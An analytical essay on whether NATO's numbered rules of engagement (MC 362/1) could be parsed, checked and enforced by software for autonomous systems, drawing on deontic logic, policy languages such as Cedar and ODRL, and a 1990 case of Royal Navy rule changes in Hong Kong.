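# NATO's Numbered Rules of Engagement as Machine-Readable Constraints for Autonomous Systems

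## What rules of engagement are, and what a machine would need from them

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives from political or military authorities on when, where and how armed forces may use force, or act in ways that others might take as provocation. NATO draws its ROE from a standing catalogue, MC 362. Each numbered entry, called a measure, permits or prohibits something. Commanders request measures for an operation, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body, grants or refuses them. The measures in force at one time form the operation's profile.

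A rules of engagement profile is a numbered list of permissions and prohibitions with blanks to fill in, so a computer could do some of the work of reading it, checking it for contradictions, and stopping an autonomous weapon or vehicle from breaking it. But the text of a profile contains only some of what governs a use of force, and people supply the rest.

### Law, policy and operational need

Legal, political and operational considerations normally shape ROE, according to NATO's *Legal Deskbook* (2010). *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook*, gives examples of each. A legal example is a UN Security Council resolution, which may fix both the mission and the force available for it, as happened for Haiti and Bosnia. For political reasons, a government may rule out certain targets or weapons to influence world opinion or keep a conflict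 from escalating. For operational reasons, a unit that goes abroad only to train may have authority to use force only in self-defence, which underlines that it is not there to fight.

The law of armed conflict, the body of international law on how parties may fight, applies whatever a profile contains. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a public model catalogue, states that policy direction may bar commanders from some actions the law allows but cannot authorize any that it forbids. Boddens Hosang, a legal official in the Dutch Ministry of Defence, points out in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that the law does not require artillery gunners to have an observer with eyes on the target, as long as they make the other decisions it demands. A directive may still forbid unobserved fire, for political or public-relations reasons,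 to keep harm to civilians below what the law would tolerate.

So a profile applies in addition to the law and does not summarise it. Software that compared an attack only with the profile would pass an unlawful attack that happened to fit the wording of a measure, because drafters leave the law out on purpose. The *Legal Deskbook* advises them not to restate it, and Boddens Hosang notes that necessity and proportionality, which bind every use of force, do not normally appear in the text of the rules. "Proportionality" also has two meanings, and a machine with a single entry for "proportionate" would get one of them wrong. In self-defence it means using no more force than the threat requires. In the law of armed conflict it forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

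A permission is not an instruction, so a machine would be wrong to read "attack is authorised" as "attack". The *Legal Deskbook* describes the ROE that the Council authorises as an upper limit, within which commanders judge whether to use force at all. Commanders may restrict the rules further for their subordinates, but they may not exceed them. Missions, tasks and tactics belong in other documents.

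### Self-defence and the mission

Military lawyers distinguish force that a unit uses to defend itself from force that it uses to accomplish its mission, for example to board a ship, hold back a crowd or attack an enemy position. A profile mainly covers mission force. Self-defense rests on a right that already exists, which Cole and colleagues tie to an attack or a threat of imminent attack (the threat is called hostile intent). A unit may then use force only if peaceful alternatives have failed, do not exist or look insufficient in the circumstances. Mission ROE generally do not limit this right.

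A system that blocked every use of force not authorised by the profile would also block lawful self-defence. The system therefore needs to test whether an action is lawful and is either authorised by a measure or justified by self-defence.

The second half of that condition varies by country. Under the US rules, commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units, though they may limit self-defence by individual members. The Canadian manual quoted in the *Legal Deskbook* allows a commander to order units not to respond even to an imminent threat. Admiral Woodward, who commanded British forces in the Falklands War, wrote that he had in effect removed part of his commanders' right of self-defence because he did not want the war to start by accident. Nations in one force may therefore disagree about where self-defence stops and the mission begins. The *Legal Deskbook* leaves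 planners to work that out for each operation, so a programmer could not hard-code the boundary.

### A U-turn, in notation

Traffic law has the same parts as a profile. Suppose drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. The rule against U-turns is a prohibition, and the sign grants a permission that is an exception to it. Neither applies away from the lights, so whether a driver may turn there depends on the default, which applies when no rule mentions an action.

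Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with such notions. It became a full branch of symbolic logic with the work of Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional scheme, which needs only one basic operator. With O for "it is obligatory that" and ¬ for "not", permission (P) and prohibition (F, for "forbidden") follow by definition:

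```
P p  =  ¬O¬p     (p is permitted: its opposite is not obligatory)
F p  =  O¬p      (p is forbidden: its opposite is obligatory)
```

O p does not imply that p is true, because people breach obligations. A logic for rules has to be able to describe those breaches.

The scheme fits rulebooks badly in two ways. It defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, so anything not prohibited is permitted by default. Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that obligations never conflict, whereas written rules often do, if only because exceptions conflict with the rules they are exceptions to. Kaewsawee (2026), in *PolicyKG*, a system for turning institutional policies into structured data, describes the established response: defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger or more specific rule overrides it.

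Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, use the U-turn to show how much hangs on the form of the exception. In their notation ⇒O introduces an obligation, ⇒P introduces a permission, and > means "is stronger than". A version that works looks like this:

```
r1:  AtTrafficLight              ⇒O  ¬UTurn
r2:  AtTrafficLight, UTurnSign   ⇒P   UTurn
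r2 > r1
```

If r2 used ⇒O instead and were the stronger rule, a driver who saw the sign would be *obliged* to turn round, which nobody intended. If the third line is missing, the error is harder to notice. Both rules apply, but neither defeats the other, so neither conclusion follows. The prohibition therefore lapses, and the turn counts as permitted in what Governatori and colleagues call the weak sense, meaning that no rule in force forbids it. A strong permission is one that some rule expressly grants.

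The difference between weak and strong permission has little practical effect in traffic rules, but it matters for the use of force. A measure that authorises boarding is meant as a strong permission. If software treats weak permission as sufficient, and two measures conflict without a ranking between them, the action will go ahead even though no one decided that it should. The remedy is to state the ranking or require strong permission before acting, and preferably both. Computing power is not an obstacle, because the time needed to draw all the conclusions in this logic grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

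### Parsing, checking, enforcing

A machine could use a profile at three levels. It could parse the profile, which means reading it as data, check it for gaps and conflicts before anyone relies on it, or enforce it by allowing or blocking what a system does. Parsing needs typed parameters, which are blanks with a stated kind of value, and fixed identifiers for the measures. Checking also needs a stated default and a priority order between rules. Enforcing needs all four, plus terms that sensors or software can evaluate. The following sections assess the catalogues and systems against these five needs.

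Civilian software already works at all three levels. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language that Amazon Web Services uses to decide who may do what inside an application. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids, and names a person, an action and a thing acted on, with optional conditions. Every entity has a type and a unique identifier. A separate schema declares which types each action accepts, and a validator uses it to catch rules that mention nonexistent attributes.

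The numbers on NATO's measures are a start on identifiers, but the blanks in the measures don't show what type of value they take. One measure in the *Legal Deskbook* authorises "DESIG force" to prevent the boarding of "DESIG vessels", where DESIG marks something for planners to fill in. The first blank takes a level of force and the second takes a set of ships, but both have the same mark. A human planner will not write "minimum" in the space for ships, but a program needs a type for that blank to rule it out. Such type checks are routine. For example, W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a web standard for expressing permissions, prohibitions and duties as data, defines a validator that makes them.

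Types do not settle what the words mean, though. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written requirements into Cedar rules. In its running example, a musician lets her band members download her new album. If the data record "band member" as a role that a user has, a member of *any* band can download the album. The rule is well formed, and every later check will pass it because those checks use the same mistaken vocabulary. *AutoCedar* therefore has a reviewer, human or model, approve the vocabulary and each condition before the model writes the policy. On 200 test cases, this produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 89 per cent, against 66 per cent when the same model wrote the policy directly. About one policy in nine still differed from the reference, in a field whose terms are much easier to define than "hostile".

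Vatsa and colleagues also have their system ask the reviewer whether a list of allowed cases is complete when the text does not settle it. The answer sets the default for unlisted cases, which in ROE depends on whose rules they are. The catalogue of Cole and colleagues requires a strong permission for anything beyond self-defence and ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight, so silence gives no further authority. The American rules, as *Rules of Engagement* describes them, mix two defaults. Measures reserved to the President, the Secretary of Defense or the most senior commanders permit actions that are otherwise restricted, while measures delegated to lower commanders restrict actions that are otherwise allowed. Absent any measure, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic. Two programs given the same short profile, one built on each set of assumptions, could therefore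 reach different conclusions about actions it leaves out.

By default, Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and when rules conflict, one that forbids always overrides one that permits. This simplicity makes strong checks possible. A tool translates two sets of rules into a logical formula, searches for a request that one set would allow and the other refuse, and returns any it finds as a counterexample. In the tests by Cutler and colleagues, this took 75 milliseconds on average. The equivalent for ROE would be a program that could show a headquarters, before an amendment took effect, exactly what the new profile allowed that the old one did not.

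But "forbid always wins" is the wrong priority order for the U-turn sign, which is meant to let a permission override a prohibition. In Cedar, the rule writer would have to put the exception in the prohibition itself, as an "unless" clause. That works when one person owns both rules, but less well when a political authority has already approved the prohibition's wording. Other schemes leave the choice to the rule writer. In a draft of the ODRL standard by W3C (2016), each policy could specify that permissions prevail, that prohibitions prevail, or that a conflict makes the whole policy invalid. The default was to make the policy invalid.

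Enforcement adds a module that every planned action has to pass. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls the rule-based kind a governor, and notes that its designer must decide in advance which rules to include, so that it copes badly with situations nobody foresaw. (It also settles a matter that nations have left open. ROE are orders in some countries and only guidance in others, and a module that blocks every departure from them treats them as orders.)

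The governor can apply a rule only if it can work out whether the rule's conditions are true. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that when a rule in that language can't be evaluated, the authoriser ignores it. Ignoring a permission results in a refusal, which is safe enough in most software, but ignoring a prohibition may let the action go through. Cedar's validator is designed to prevent most such failures by checking beforehand that each condition refers to data of the right type. It could ensure that a field called "hostile intent" held either true or false, but not that the value was correct.

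Some terms in ROE are much easier to evaluate than others. Coordinates show whether a position is inside a designated zone. American forces may attack a force that the proper authority has declared hostile without waiting for it to act. The test is then the force's status, and software can at least compare an identified unit with a list. Without such a declaration, the test is conduct, and a person or machine has to judge what the other side is about to do. Proportionality in attack is harder still because it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and in 2020 Nallur knew of no governor that could make that inference.

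One option is to change the measures. Boddens Hosang thinks the classic concept of ROE can cope with autonomous weapons, but that authorities may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for particular weapons. Such rules could use ranges, speeds and zones from the weapon's own sensors, and leave interpreting words like "hostile" to the people who decide whether to switch it on.

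## NATO's catalogue, MC 362

NATO's catalogue already has some measures of the kind Boddens Hosang has in mind. One forbids forces to enter a designated area, and a navigation system could check its position against the area's coordinates. Another authorises force to prevent serious crimes that are about to happen, but no sensor can detect that such a crime is imminent. Commanders request both measures by number.

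### Versions

"MC" stands for the Military Committee, in which the member states' chiefs of defence advise the Council. In a concept for peace support operations, NATO (1997) listed MC 362 as still under development. A revision, MC 362/1, followed in 2003. The *Legal Deskbook* dates it to July, while Lin (2014), in *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement*, says it was adopted on 27 June and published on 30 June. Lin, a lieutenant colonel teaching at Taiwan's National Defense University, worked from the text of MC 362/1 and describes far more of the catalogue than the *Legal Deskbook* does.

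The 2003 document contains a policy, which defines terms and sets out how commanders obtain measures, and the catalogue itself. Its rules cover land, sea and air, in situations from peacetime to armed conflict. A single operation may draw on very different parts of the catalogue. During the Libyan campaign of 2011, according to Lin, NATO forces boarded 300 ships to enforce an arms embargo, and aircraft flew more than 9,700 strike sorties.

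NATO has since revised the catalogue again. Its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) lists "MC 0362/2 NATO Rules of Engagement" as a reference, without a date. The previous edition still listed MC 362/1. That edition dates from February 2019, according to its British reissue, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2023). MC 362/2 therefore probably appeared between February 2019 and August 2025, although reference lists can lag behind the documents they cite. NATO does not appear to have published the revision's exact date or text, so the public evidence describes the 2003 version, whose wording and numbers may since have changed.

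MC 362/1 is unclassified, according to the *Legal Deskbook*, but the rules chosen from it become classified once they are part of an operation plan. A Canadian military lawyer told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that allied states do not usually disclose their ROE, partly because opponents would learn their tactics. Outside researchers can therefore build a parser from the published examples but must test it on invented profiles.

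### Series and numbers

The number of a measure has three digits. The first two identify the series and the last identifies the measure within it, so 132 belongs to series 13, on preventing others from boarding, detaining or seizing civilian property. The *Legal Deskbook* picks out five series, which deal with interference in civilian activities (14), boarding (17), tear gas and similar agents (32), force in particular kinds of operation (33) and attack (42). Lin describes seventeen, with a sample of the wording in each. Some of them have little to do with shooting:

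| Series | Subject | Sample measure, in outline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Geographic positioning of own forces | Entering designated land areas, airspace or territorial waters | Prohibited |
| 15 | Warnings | Warning designated ships, aircraft, vehicles or people | Prohibited |
| 17 | Boarding | Boarding designated craft for designated purposes, by force if they resist | Authorised |
| 18 | Detention or seizure | Detaining or seizing designated craft, people or goods in designated circumstances | Authorised |
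| 23 | Identification before an engagement | Identifying a potential target by sight or by listed technical means | Required |
| 37 | Electronic countermeasures | Using countermeasures against listed kinds of sensor, radio link and radar | Authorised |
| 42 | Attack | Attacking designated forces in designated circumstances | Authorised |

A measure's number does not show whether it permits or prohibits. Lin quotes a measure in series 13 that prohibits exactly the use of force that measure 132 authorises. Software has to read the end of the measure's sentence, or look the number up in a table, to tell which it is.

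The sample wording in series 23 requires forces to establish a target's identity, for instance by eye or with a thermal imager. In deontic logic this is an obligation rather than a permission or prohibition, and it acts as a condition on permissions in other series. A program that classified every measure as "permit" or "forbid" could not represent this obligation, and might then allow an attack that series 42 authorises even though nobody had properly identified the target.

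Lin describes the catalogue's stated default as restrictive: except in self-defence, a commander must treat any action the series cover as not authorised unless a measure authorises it. In the terms of the U-turn example, NATO requires a strong permission. This default is safer for a machine because a measure missing from the file leads to a refusal.

Although forces may not act without authority under that default, a prohibition is still useful when it makes an exception to a wider permission. Suppose one measure authorises the boarding of all merchant ships in a certain area, and another prohibits the boarding of ships from a certain country. Both measures apply to a ship from that country in the area. A human reader will guess that the prohibition is the exception. A program needs a priority order to reach the same result, and the public descriptions of MC 362/1 do not contain one. Letting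 prohibitions always override permissions, as Cedar does, would work here, but not where the exception is a permission, as with the U-turn sign. For example, the Council might close a stretch of territorial water to the force and then authorise one vessel to enter it.

Sources differ on what some series numbers cover. Lin gives 34 as the series that prohibits or restricts particular weapons. Nicolas Lange, a legal adviser in the Belgian armed forces, puts weapon restrictions at 35 and computer network attacks at 34 in his 2015 slides, *Rules of Engagement*. One of them may have made a mistake, or Lange may have drawn on another organisation's catalogue, since he lists the series under a joint heading for NATO, the UN and the EU. Either way, a program that received a measure beginning with 34, without the catalogue's name and version, could mistake a ban on a weapon for a rule about computer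 network attacks.

### The parts of a measure

The *Legal Deskbook* prints a handful of measures as examples of those in common use. All of them end in "is authorised", and the rest of each sentence divides into a few parts:

| Measure | Force or means | Purpose | Whom or what it protects | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 (with blanks) | DESIG force | Prevent boarding, detention or seizure | DESIG vessels, aircraft, vehicles or property | None |
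| 132 (for NATO property) | Minimum force | Prevent boarding, detention or seizure | NATO vessels, aircraft, vehicles or property | None |
| 321 | Chemical riot control agents | Crowd control | Not stated | Restrictions in "Reference X" |
| 331 | Up to non-deadly force | Prevent interference | NATO-led personnel | During the conduct of the mission |
| 337 | Minimum force | Prevent serious crimes | Not stated | Crimes occurring or about to occur, in all circumstances |

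The table has no column for who may act because the measures, unlike Cedar's rules, do not name anyone. A program has to get that information elsewhere, presumably from the addressees of the message that puts the measure into force. Copying the measures out of their messages into a separate file would lose this information.

The force column mixes two kinds of limit. "Non-deadly" is a fixed cap that applies however serious the interference becomes. "Minimum force" depends on the threat, and the *Legal Deskbook* explains it as force limited in intensity and duration so that it stays proportionate. It is unclear from the wording of 337 whether deadly force could ever be the minimum. So a programmer can't rank the two phrases on one scale. They need separate fields, one for the cap and one for the requirement to use no more force than necessary, and a measure may have a value in only one of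 them.

Lin explains that when planners select a measure, they must specify each item marked DESIG ("designated"), which may be a person, a piece of equipment, a ship, an aircraft, an area, a set of circumstances, a method or a country. That list is close to a set of parameter types. Ships, areas and countries are easy to store as data because registries, coordinates and standard country codes already exist. Circumstances are much harder. A planner might write "at night", which can be checked against a clock, or "if the crew is uncooperative", which depends on someone's opinion of the crew.

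Measure 321 refers to another document, "Reference X", and its limits are unknown until someone has found and encoded that document. Measure 337 can be read on its own, but it uses the term "serious crimes" without specifying whose criminal law determines what is serious. *NATO Rules of Engagement*, a book by Guldahl Cooper (2019), discusses the alliance's terms for uses of force at length. According to its abstract, reprinted by International Law Reporter (2020), many of the concepts in NATO's ROE are unclear, which may harm the people involved and the mission.

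### Matching measures to events

The series on attack shows how much interpretation a numbered measure can need before it is usable. Measure 421, on hostile intent, depends on guidance outside its text. The neighbouring measures rely less on such guidance. Lin reproduces teaching scenarios from the NATO School in Oberammergau, Germany, that apply these to patrols of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan.

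In one scenario, a group fires rockets and rifles at a patrol. The patrol may shoot back in self-defence without any measure. In another, a group is placing a bomb on a road that patrols often use. Lin classes this as a hostile act, and measure 422 authorises attacks on those who commit or directly contribute to such an act. In a third, attackers ambush a patrol and then flee on motorcycles. The patrol may pursue and attack them under measure 425, which covers forces that have previously attacked.

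Lin also describes the pursuit as continuing self-defence and calls it "extended self-defence". The *Legal Deskbook* uses that label for the defence of other friendly forces nearby, so a data field called "extended self-defence" would have two meanings. When 425 is missing from the profile, the patrol may give chase only if pursuit counts as self-defence. Otherwise, it has to stop when the threat ends. Nations may disagree on whether pursuit counts, as they do on other limits of self-defence.

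### One number, two texts

The *Legal Deskbook* prints the two texts under 132 one after the other without comment, so it is unclear what the number identifies. This may be an editing slip, but more likely one text is the blank measure and the other is the same measure after a planner has filled it in, with "minimum" for the force and "NATO" for the vessels and other property.

Lin's samples support this. The wording in series 16, 17 and 33 offers "minimum or designated" force, so a planner can accept the minimum or specify something else. One sample in series 33 authorises such force to prevent interference with NATO's personnel during a mission. Measure 331 in the *Legal Deskbook* matches this sample, except that it specifies "up to non-deadly force" instead of offering the choice. It too looks like a completed measure that has kept the number of the blank one.

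If so, 132 identifies a template, and a force receives a completed copy. The numbering would allow the Council to authorise two copies for one operation, such as one permitting minimum force to protect NATO's own ships and another permitting a different level of force to protect chartered ships that carry food aid. Two captains could then both report "132 in force" and mean different things. An order to cancel 132 would be worse, because it would be unclear whether it removed one copy or both.

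A reliable machine-readable identifier would have to combine the catalogue version, the measure number and a reference to the message that authorised the specific text. The number is still useful because it lets software find every completed copy of measure 132 and compare what planners put in the blanks, and it stays the same when a nation translates the rules.

Even a fully completed 132 may not have the same effect on every ship, because it covers property. The *Legal Deskbook* explains that the United States and some other countries accept force in defence of certain designated property. Others hold that deadly force is never justified for property alone. Britain and Canada rule it out at home but may allow it abroad in tightly controlled circumstances. If the Council designated deadly force to protect cargo, only some of the ships could use that authority.

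### From request to implementation

In Lange's outline, planning begins at the political level, where the Council and the Military Committee issue guidelines. One of NATO's strategic commanders then has an operation plan drawn up, with the proposed ROE in its Annex E. Operations officers draft the annex. According to the *Legal Deskbook*, lawyers have an advisory role that includes checking that the annex is consistent with international law, the mandate and the laws of the contributing nations.

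Suppose that the plan is to escort aid ships, and that the staff want measure 132 to cover them. The request then passes through a series of messages:

1. A ROEREQ asks for the measure. A subordinate headquarters sends it to a senior one, or to the Council.
2. The request goes through the Military Committee to the Council. The Council considers the rules as a document of their own, separate from the operation plan, even though the two travel together. (For a contingency plan, which prepares for an operation that may never take place, the rules go to the Military Committee for approval.)
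3. A ROEAUTH grants the measure, or a ROEDENY refuses it.
4. A ROEIMPL puts the granted measure into effect for a particular operation. Lange describes this as a military step that runs down the chain of command, as the request ran up it.
5. ROEAMPS add amplification where a measure needs it, for example to explain which ships count as aid ships.
6. ROESUMS summarise the measures that the authorities have approved or changed so far.

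Software that kept a profile up to date would have to handle each type of message differently. A request doesn't change the profile, while an authorisation raises the limit of what commanders may implement, but units must wait for the ROEIMPL before acting on it. An amplification can change what a measure allows without changing its number, so a program that compared only lists of numbers would miss the change. To catch errors, a headquarters could rebuild the profile from the individual messages and compare it with the latest summary. A mismatch would show that a message had been lost or misread.

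Commanders may narrow what the Council has authorised but may not exceed it, so one who needs more has to send another request. Leaving self-defence aside, the sets of permitted actions fit inside one another (⊆ means "is contained in"):

```
permitted(ship)  ⊆  permitted(force)  ⊆  permitted(Council)
```

Cedar's comparison tool can check this sort of property. Any action that the lower level allows and the higher one does not is an error, whatever the reasons behind the rules. The check would also catch outdated copies, a common fault in distributed systems, such as when the Council withdraws a measure and a ship keeps using last week's version. But it works only on the parts of a profile that somebody has encoded. If a commander narrows 132 with a paragraph of prose, the tool cannot check whether the paragraph narrows it.

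After the Council approves a set of rules, each member state is responsible for applying it to its own forces and may attach caveats (national reservations about particular measures). Some caveats follow from national law, often on self-defence, and others from a different reading of international law or the UN mandate. A country may refuse to use tear gas or rubber bullets as a matter of policy, keep its troops out of part of the area, or lack the necessary equipment. MC 362/1 calls for nations to give notice of such differences so that commanders can plan around them.

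In Belgium, according to Lange, the defence ministry reviews the rules, adds a legal caveat if one is needed and translates the text between Dutch, French and English. The chief of defence then issues a national operation order. Its own Annex E contains the caveats, national amplifications and a soldier's aide-memoire. A program on a Belgian ship would therefore have to load the national order as well as the NATO profile and apply whichever limit was tighter.

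Soldiers usually carry a card with a plain-language version of the rules. The *Legal Deskbook* stresses that the card complements the ROEIMPL message and does not replace it. Cards simplify the details that a machine would need, though developers would be tempted to use them as input because they are short and often unclassified.

### Dormant measures

A crisis may not leave time to get the Council's approval. MC 362/1 therefore provides for dormant ROE, which the authorities approve in advance but which take effect only if a particular contingency occurs. For example, the Council might approve 132 for merchant ships but keep it dormant until somebody attacks a merchant ship in the area. Lange also lists retained ROE, which a named authority has to release, and a "release authority matrix" that records the authority for each measure.

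A profile therefore includes dormant measures as well as what is allowed now. Each entry needs a status, and each dormant entry also needs its trigger. Dropping the status would be the most dangerous parsing mistake, because every dormant measure would then appear active.

Triggers vary as much as designated circumstances do in how reliably a program can detect them. A program can watch for a ship crossing a line on a chart, but it can't reliably decide that a demonstration has turned into an uprising. Even the attack on a merchant ship can be ambiguous, since a collision or a warning shot might look like one in the data. The definition in the *Legal Deskbook* also doesn't specify whether, once the contingency is over, the measure lapses, returns to its dormant state or remains in force until someone cancels it.

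A cautious designer would keep every dormant measure switched off until a message from a named person activated it. This would lose some of the speed that advance approval was meant to provide, but much less than a new request to the Council would. Automatic activation is easier to defend when the trigger consists only of coordinates and times, provided that the authorities who approved the measure knew a machine would apply it.

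### Formatted messages

NATO has long exchanged much of its routine information in messages with a fixed layout. The two main documents, according to a French Ministry of Defence list of standards, are ADatP-3, the system for formatting message text, and APP-11, the NATO Message Catalogue. Systematic, a software company that works with these formats, counts more than 400 messages in the latest version of APP-11. Computers can exchange them in XML, a common format for structured data.

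Systematic describes the APP-11 catalogue as covering every aspect of NATO operations, which would include ROE, but public descriptions do not show whether it contains the ROE messages or what fields they have. There is better evidence from the US Army. Army Study Guide's *Report and Message Formats* lists a ROEIMPL message for implementing or cancelling a specific rule of engagement. The *Legal Deskbook* recommends formatted messages for requests, and the Sanremo Handbook prints samples for its own catalogue. NATO's ROE messages therefore probably have some kind of fixed format, but it is unclear which of their fields are free text.

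The published measures suggest which parts of a message could go in fixed fields and which would have to remain free text. The sender, the addressees, the time, the measure number and the choice between implementing and cancelling all suit fixed fields, as do some of the blanks in the measures if the format assigns each a type. Amplifications and a commander's reasons for a request are explanations in words. A format can reserve space for them and limit their length, but a program that receives the message can determine only that the space contains text. An XML schema could ensure that every ROEIMPL had a valid measure number and at least one addressee, but it would still accept a message whose amplification contradicted the measure above it.

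### Orders in some countries, guidance in others

When soldiers breach NATO's rules, national law determines the consequences. According to the *Legal Deskbook*, some countries treat ROE only as guidance, with little legal effect of their own, while others treat them as orders and can punish a breach like any other disobedience. Lin's article says most countries treat them as orders, but the *Legal Deskbook* passage it relies on does not say how many do.

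Belgium is one of those countries. Lange classes ROE as a lawful order, not as law. Under Belgian criminal law, a "legitimate reason" can justify an act, and an order may provide one if it came before the act, had a legal basis and came from a legitimate Belgian authority. A message from NATO headquarters does not come from a Belgian authority, so the national operation order is important.

Soldiers may also want to cite the rules as a legal defence. In an interview about his doctoral research (University of Amsterdam, 2026), the Dutch military lawyer Van Hoek said that, in the Dutch view, service personnel who comply with the rules they are given use force lawfully. The *Legal Deskbook* is more cautious, treating compliance with rules that the Council has authorised as relevant to whether an act was wrongful, but probably not decisive. The cautious view fits NATO's drafting, because the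 rules leave most of the law of armed conflict unstated.

These differences affect what an enforcement module should do when an operator wants to depart from the profile. If the rules are orders, blocking the action prevents an offence. If they are guidance, the operator may be entitled to depart from them, and it would be closer to the law for the module to warn the operator and record the reasons. Two allied ships with the same software and the same text of rule 132 might therefore need different settings. Both would need to log the national order in force at the time, since a court examining an incident would apply national law.

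## Hong Kong, 1990: a real request to change coded rules

In May 1990 the authorities in Hong Kong, then a British colony, asked London to loosen the numbered rules for the Royal Navy's patrol craft there. A declassified British file, FCO 40/2935, *Armed incursions by China and Royal Navy rules of engagement*, contains the codes they wanted to change and the arguments about them. Public descriptions of MC 362/1 explain how a request reaches the Council but do not show what officials write to one another while they consider it.

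The 1990 rules are British national ones. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine on legal support (2018) lists the UK Manual of National Rules of Engagement separately from MC 362/1. One page of the 1990 rules has the footer "NATO 119(2)", which isn't enough to show that NATO wrote them. The British codes also look different from NATO's. Each has a letter after the number that shows how far a ship may go in the activity the number covers.

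### The incidents

The best-known incident began on the night of 2 May 1990. The colony's Secretary for Security described it two weeks later in the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Intrusion into Hong Kong waters by a Chinese vessel* (1990). Two undercover policemen had hired a tug, a lighter (a cargo barge) and five crew to trap a gang suspected of smuggling stolen cars to China. Before dawn the gang loaded three Mercedes, and the vessels sailed with four men on board who wore what looked like Chinese official uniforms. At least one of the men was armed.

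Shortly after five, a Marine Police launch told the tug to stop, but it refused. When the launch tried to come alongside, somebody pointed a weapon at it. A Chinese Border Inspection vessel arrived but would not help. The police commander decided not to escalate, and the tug, the lighter, the cars, the crew and both policemen ended up in China.

The policemen returned that evening. Francis Maude (1990), a Foreign Office minister, wrote in a draft letter that the crew returned some four weeks later and that a meeting of border officials settled the matter. The Governor had wanted it handled that way. According to *Detaining of Hong Kong Police by Chinese* (1990), a Foreign and Commonwealth Office brief, he took the incident very seriously but did not wish to "raise the temperature".

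There were other such cases. In January a Chinese patrol vessel had intercepted a Hong Kong fishing boat about 3 kilometres inside Hong Kong waters. *Incidents involving incursions by Chinese Patrol Vessels (CPVs)* (1991) records that the vessel's crew brandished weapons at a police launch and took the fishing boat away. In another anti-smuggling operation, two uniformed men pointed pistols at police officers, but holstered them when the police identified themselves.

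The Secretary for Security counted 45 incursions in 1988, 21 in 1989 and 16 by the middle of May 1990. The 1990 rate was about twice that of 1989, but no higher than that of 1988.

### Who asked and who answered

The Governor sent the request to London on 11 May and added some general caveats. The changes came from the Commander British Forces. Minutes of the Executive Council of Hong Kong (1990) from that June name the two men as Sir David Wilson and Major General Peter Duffell.

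In *Hong Kong*, a minute of 17 May, A R Paul (1990) gave the first reaction of the Foreign Office's Hong Kong Department. Paul and the Ministry of Defence both thought the proposals went slightly too far, even with the caveats, and created a "real and unnecessary risk of unintentional escalation". The ministry had drafted a more cautious version, which Paul supported.

Two requests for ministers' approval followed. *Hong Kong Patrol Craft* (1990), by R P Hatfield of the Ministry of Defence, went to the Minister for the Armed Forces on 21 May and described the package as "four minor changes". Paul (1990) recommended it to Maude on 24 May in *Royal Navy in Hong Kong*. By then the Governor and the commander had accepted the reduced version. The two submissions record what officials in London and Hong Kong agreed, but not how the ministers replied.

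Paul noted that the Marine Police were mainly responsible for policing these waters, with the Navy as back-up. In the notable incidents of early 1990, the police had made whatever contact there was with the Chinese vessels. So the officials were writing rules for encounters that the Navy had not yet had.

Three of the four changes look like this in *Proposed Changes to Hong Kong ROE (Peacock Class Vessels)* (1990), an annex that the Ministry of Defence drew up (Peacock was the class of patrol craft):

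| Rule | Existing option | Proposed option | What London held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510, carrying small arms | C: live ammunition allowed, but no loaded weapons without a specific armed threat | D: loaded weapons allowed, for pistols and rifles only | Loaded machine guns without such a threat |
| 590, showing and firing weapons | C: for maintaining radar contact only | B, in addition: displaying small arms, but not towards the other side | Pointing the weapons |
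| 550, harassment | A: no action that anyone might conceivably construe as harassment | C: screening a vessel from harassment | "Riding off" |

The fourth change was to rule 660, on escorting. It would let a patrol craft ensure that a Chinese vessel that had strayed into Hong Kong waters left when told to.

### Loaded weapons

Option 510D mattered most to the Navy's boarding parties. They worked from a small fast boat that might be some distance from the ship, and Hatfield wanted them to be realistically able to react if somebody threatened them. He kept 510C for machine guns because he saw loading those as a further escalation.

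Two options of the same rule would therefore be in force together, each for a different type of weapon. Software that stored only one letter per rule would overwrite C with D and let sailors load the machine guns as well. The annex also defines non-automatic weapons with a short list that includes the SA80, a British service rifle that can fire automatically, so a program would have to follow the list and ignore how the weapon works.

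The codes were sometimes more exact than the prose about them. Paul summarised the concession as allowing sailors to carry arms with live ammunition, but 510C already allowed that. The concession allowed them to load their weapons.

Hatfield also argued for 510D on the grounds that the Navy had recently made the same change worldwide so that armed guards could deal with terrorists. Officials repeated the point in their draft reply to the Governor, headed *Rules of Engagement*, and called the match precise. Consistency is a good reason to prefer one option to another, because crews move between ships and stations, but the code 510D does not record that reason. If the terrorist threat faded and the Navy reversed its worldwide change, someone would have to find these papers to learn that Hong Kong also had a local reason for the rule.

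### Screening, riding off and escorting

Under 550A, a patrol craft could hardly move between a Chinese vessel and a police launch, since the Chinese crew might well regard that as harassment. Option C permits this manoeuvre, which the Navy called screening.

The commander had also wanted permission for riding off, which means manoeuvring close to another vessel to force it off course. Hatfield described this as the next higher and more aggressive level of response, especially as the patrol craft would probably be much larger than its opponent. He thought screening was enough to protect the launch. A screening ship blocks the way but lets the other crew decide whether to stop or turn, whereas riding off removes that choice, and a collision would do more harm to the smaller vessel.

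Officials also asked whether the rule fitted the event that had prompted the request, which they called the Pillar Point incident (evidently the one of 2–3 May). The draft reply to the Governor expressed doubt that either screening or riding off would have been relevant, and suggested that rules 670, 680, 690 and 700 were far more appropriate. The package still changed rule 550 and did not change those four.

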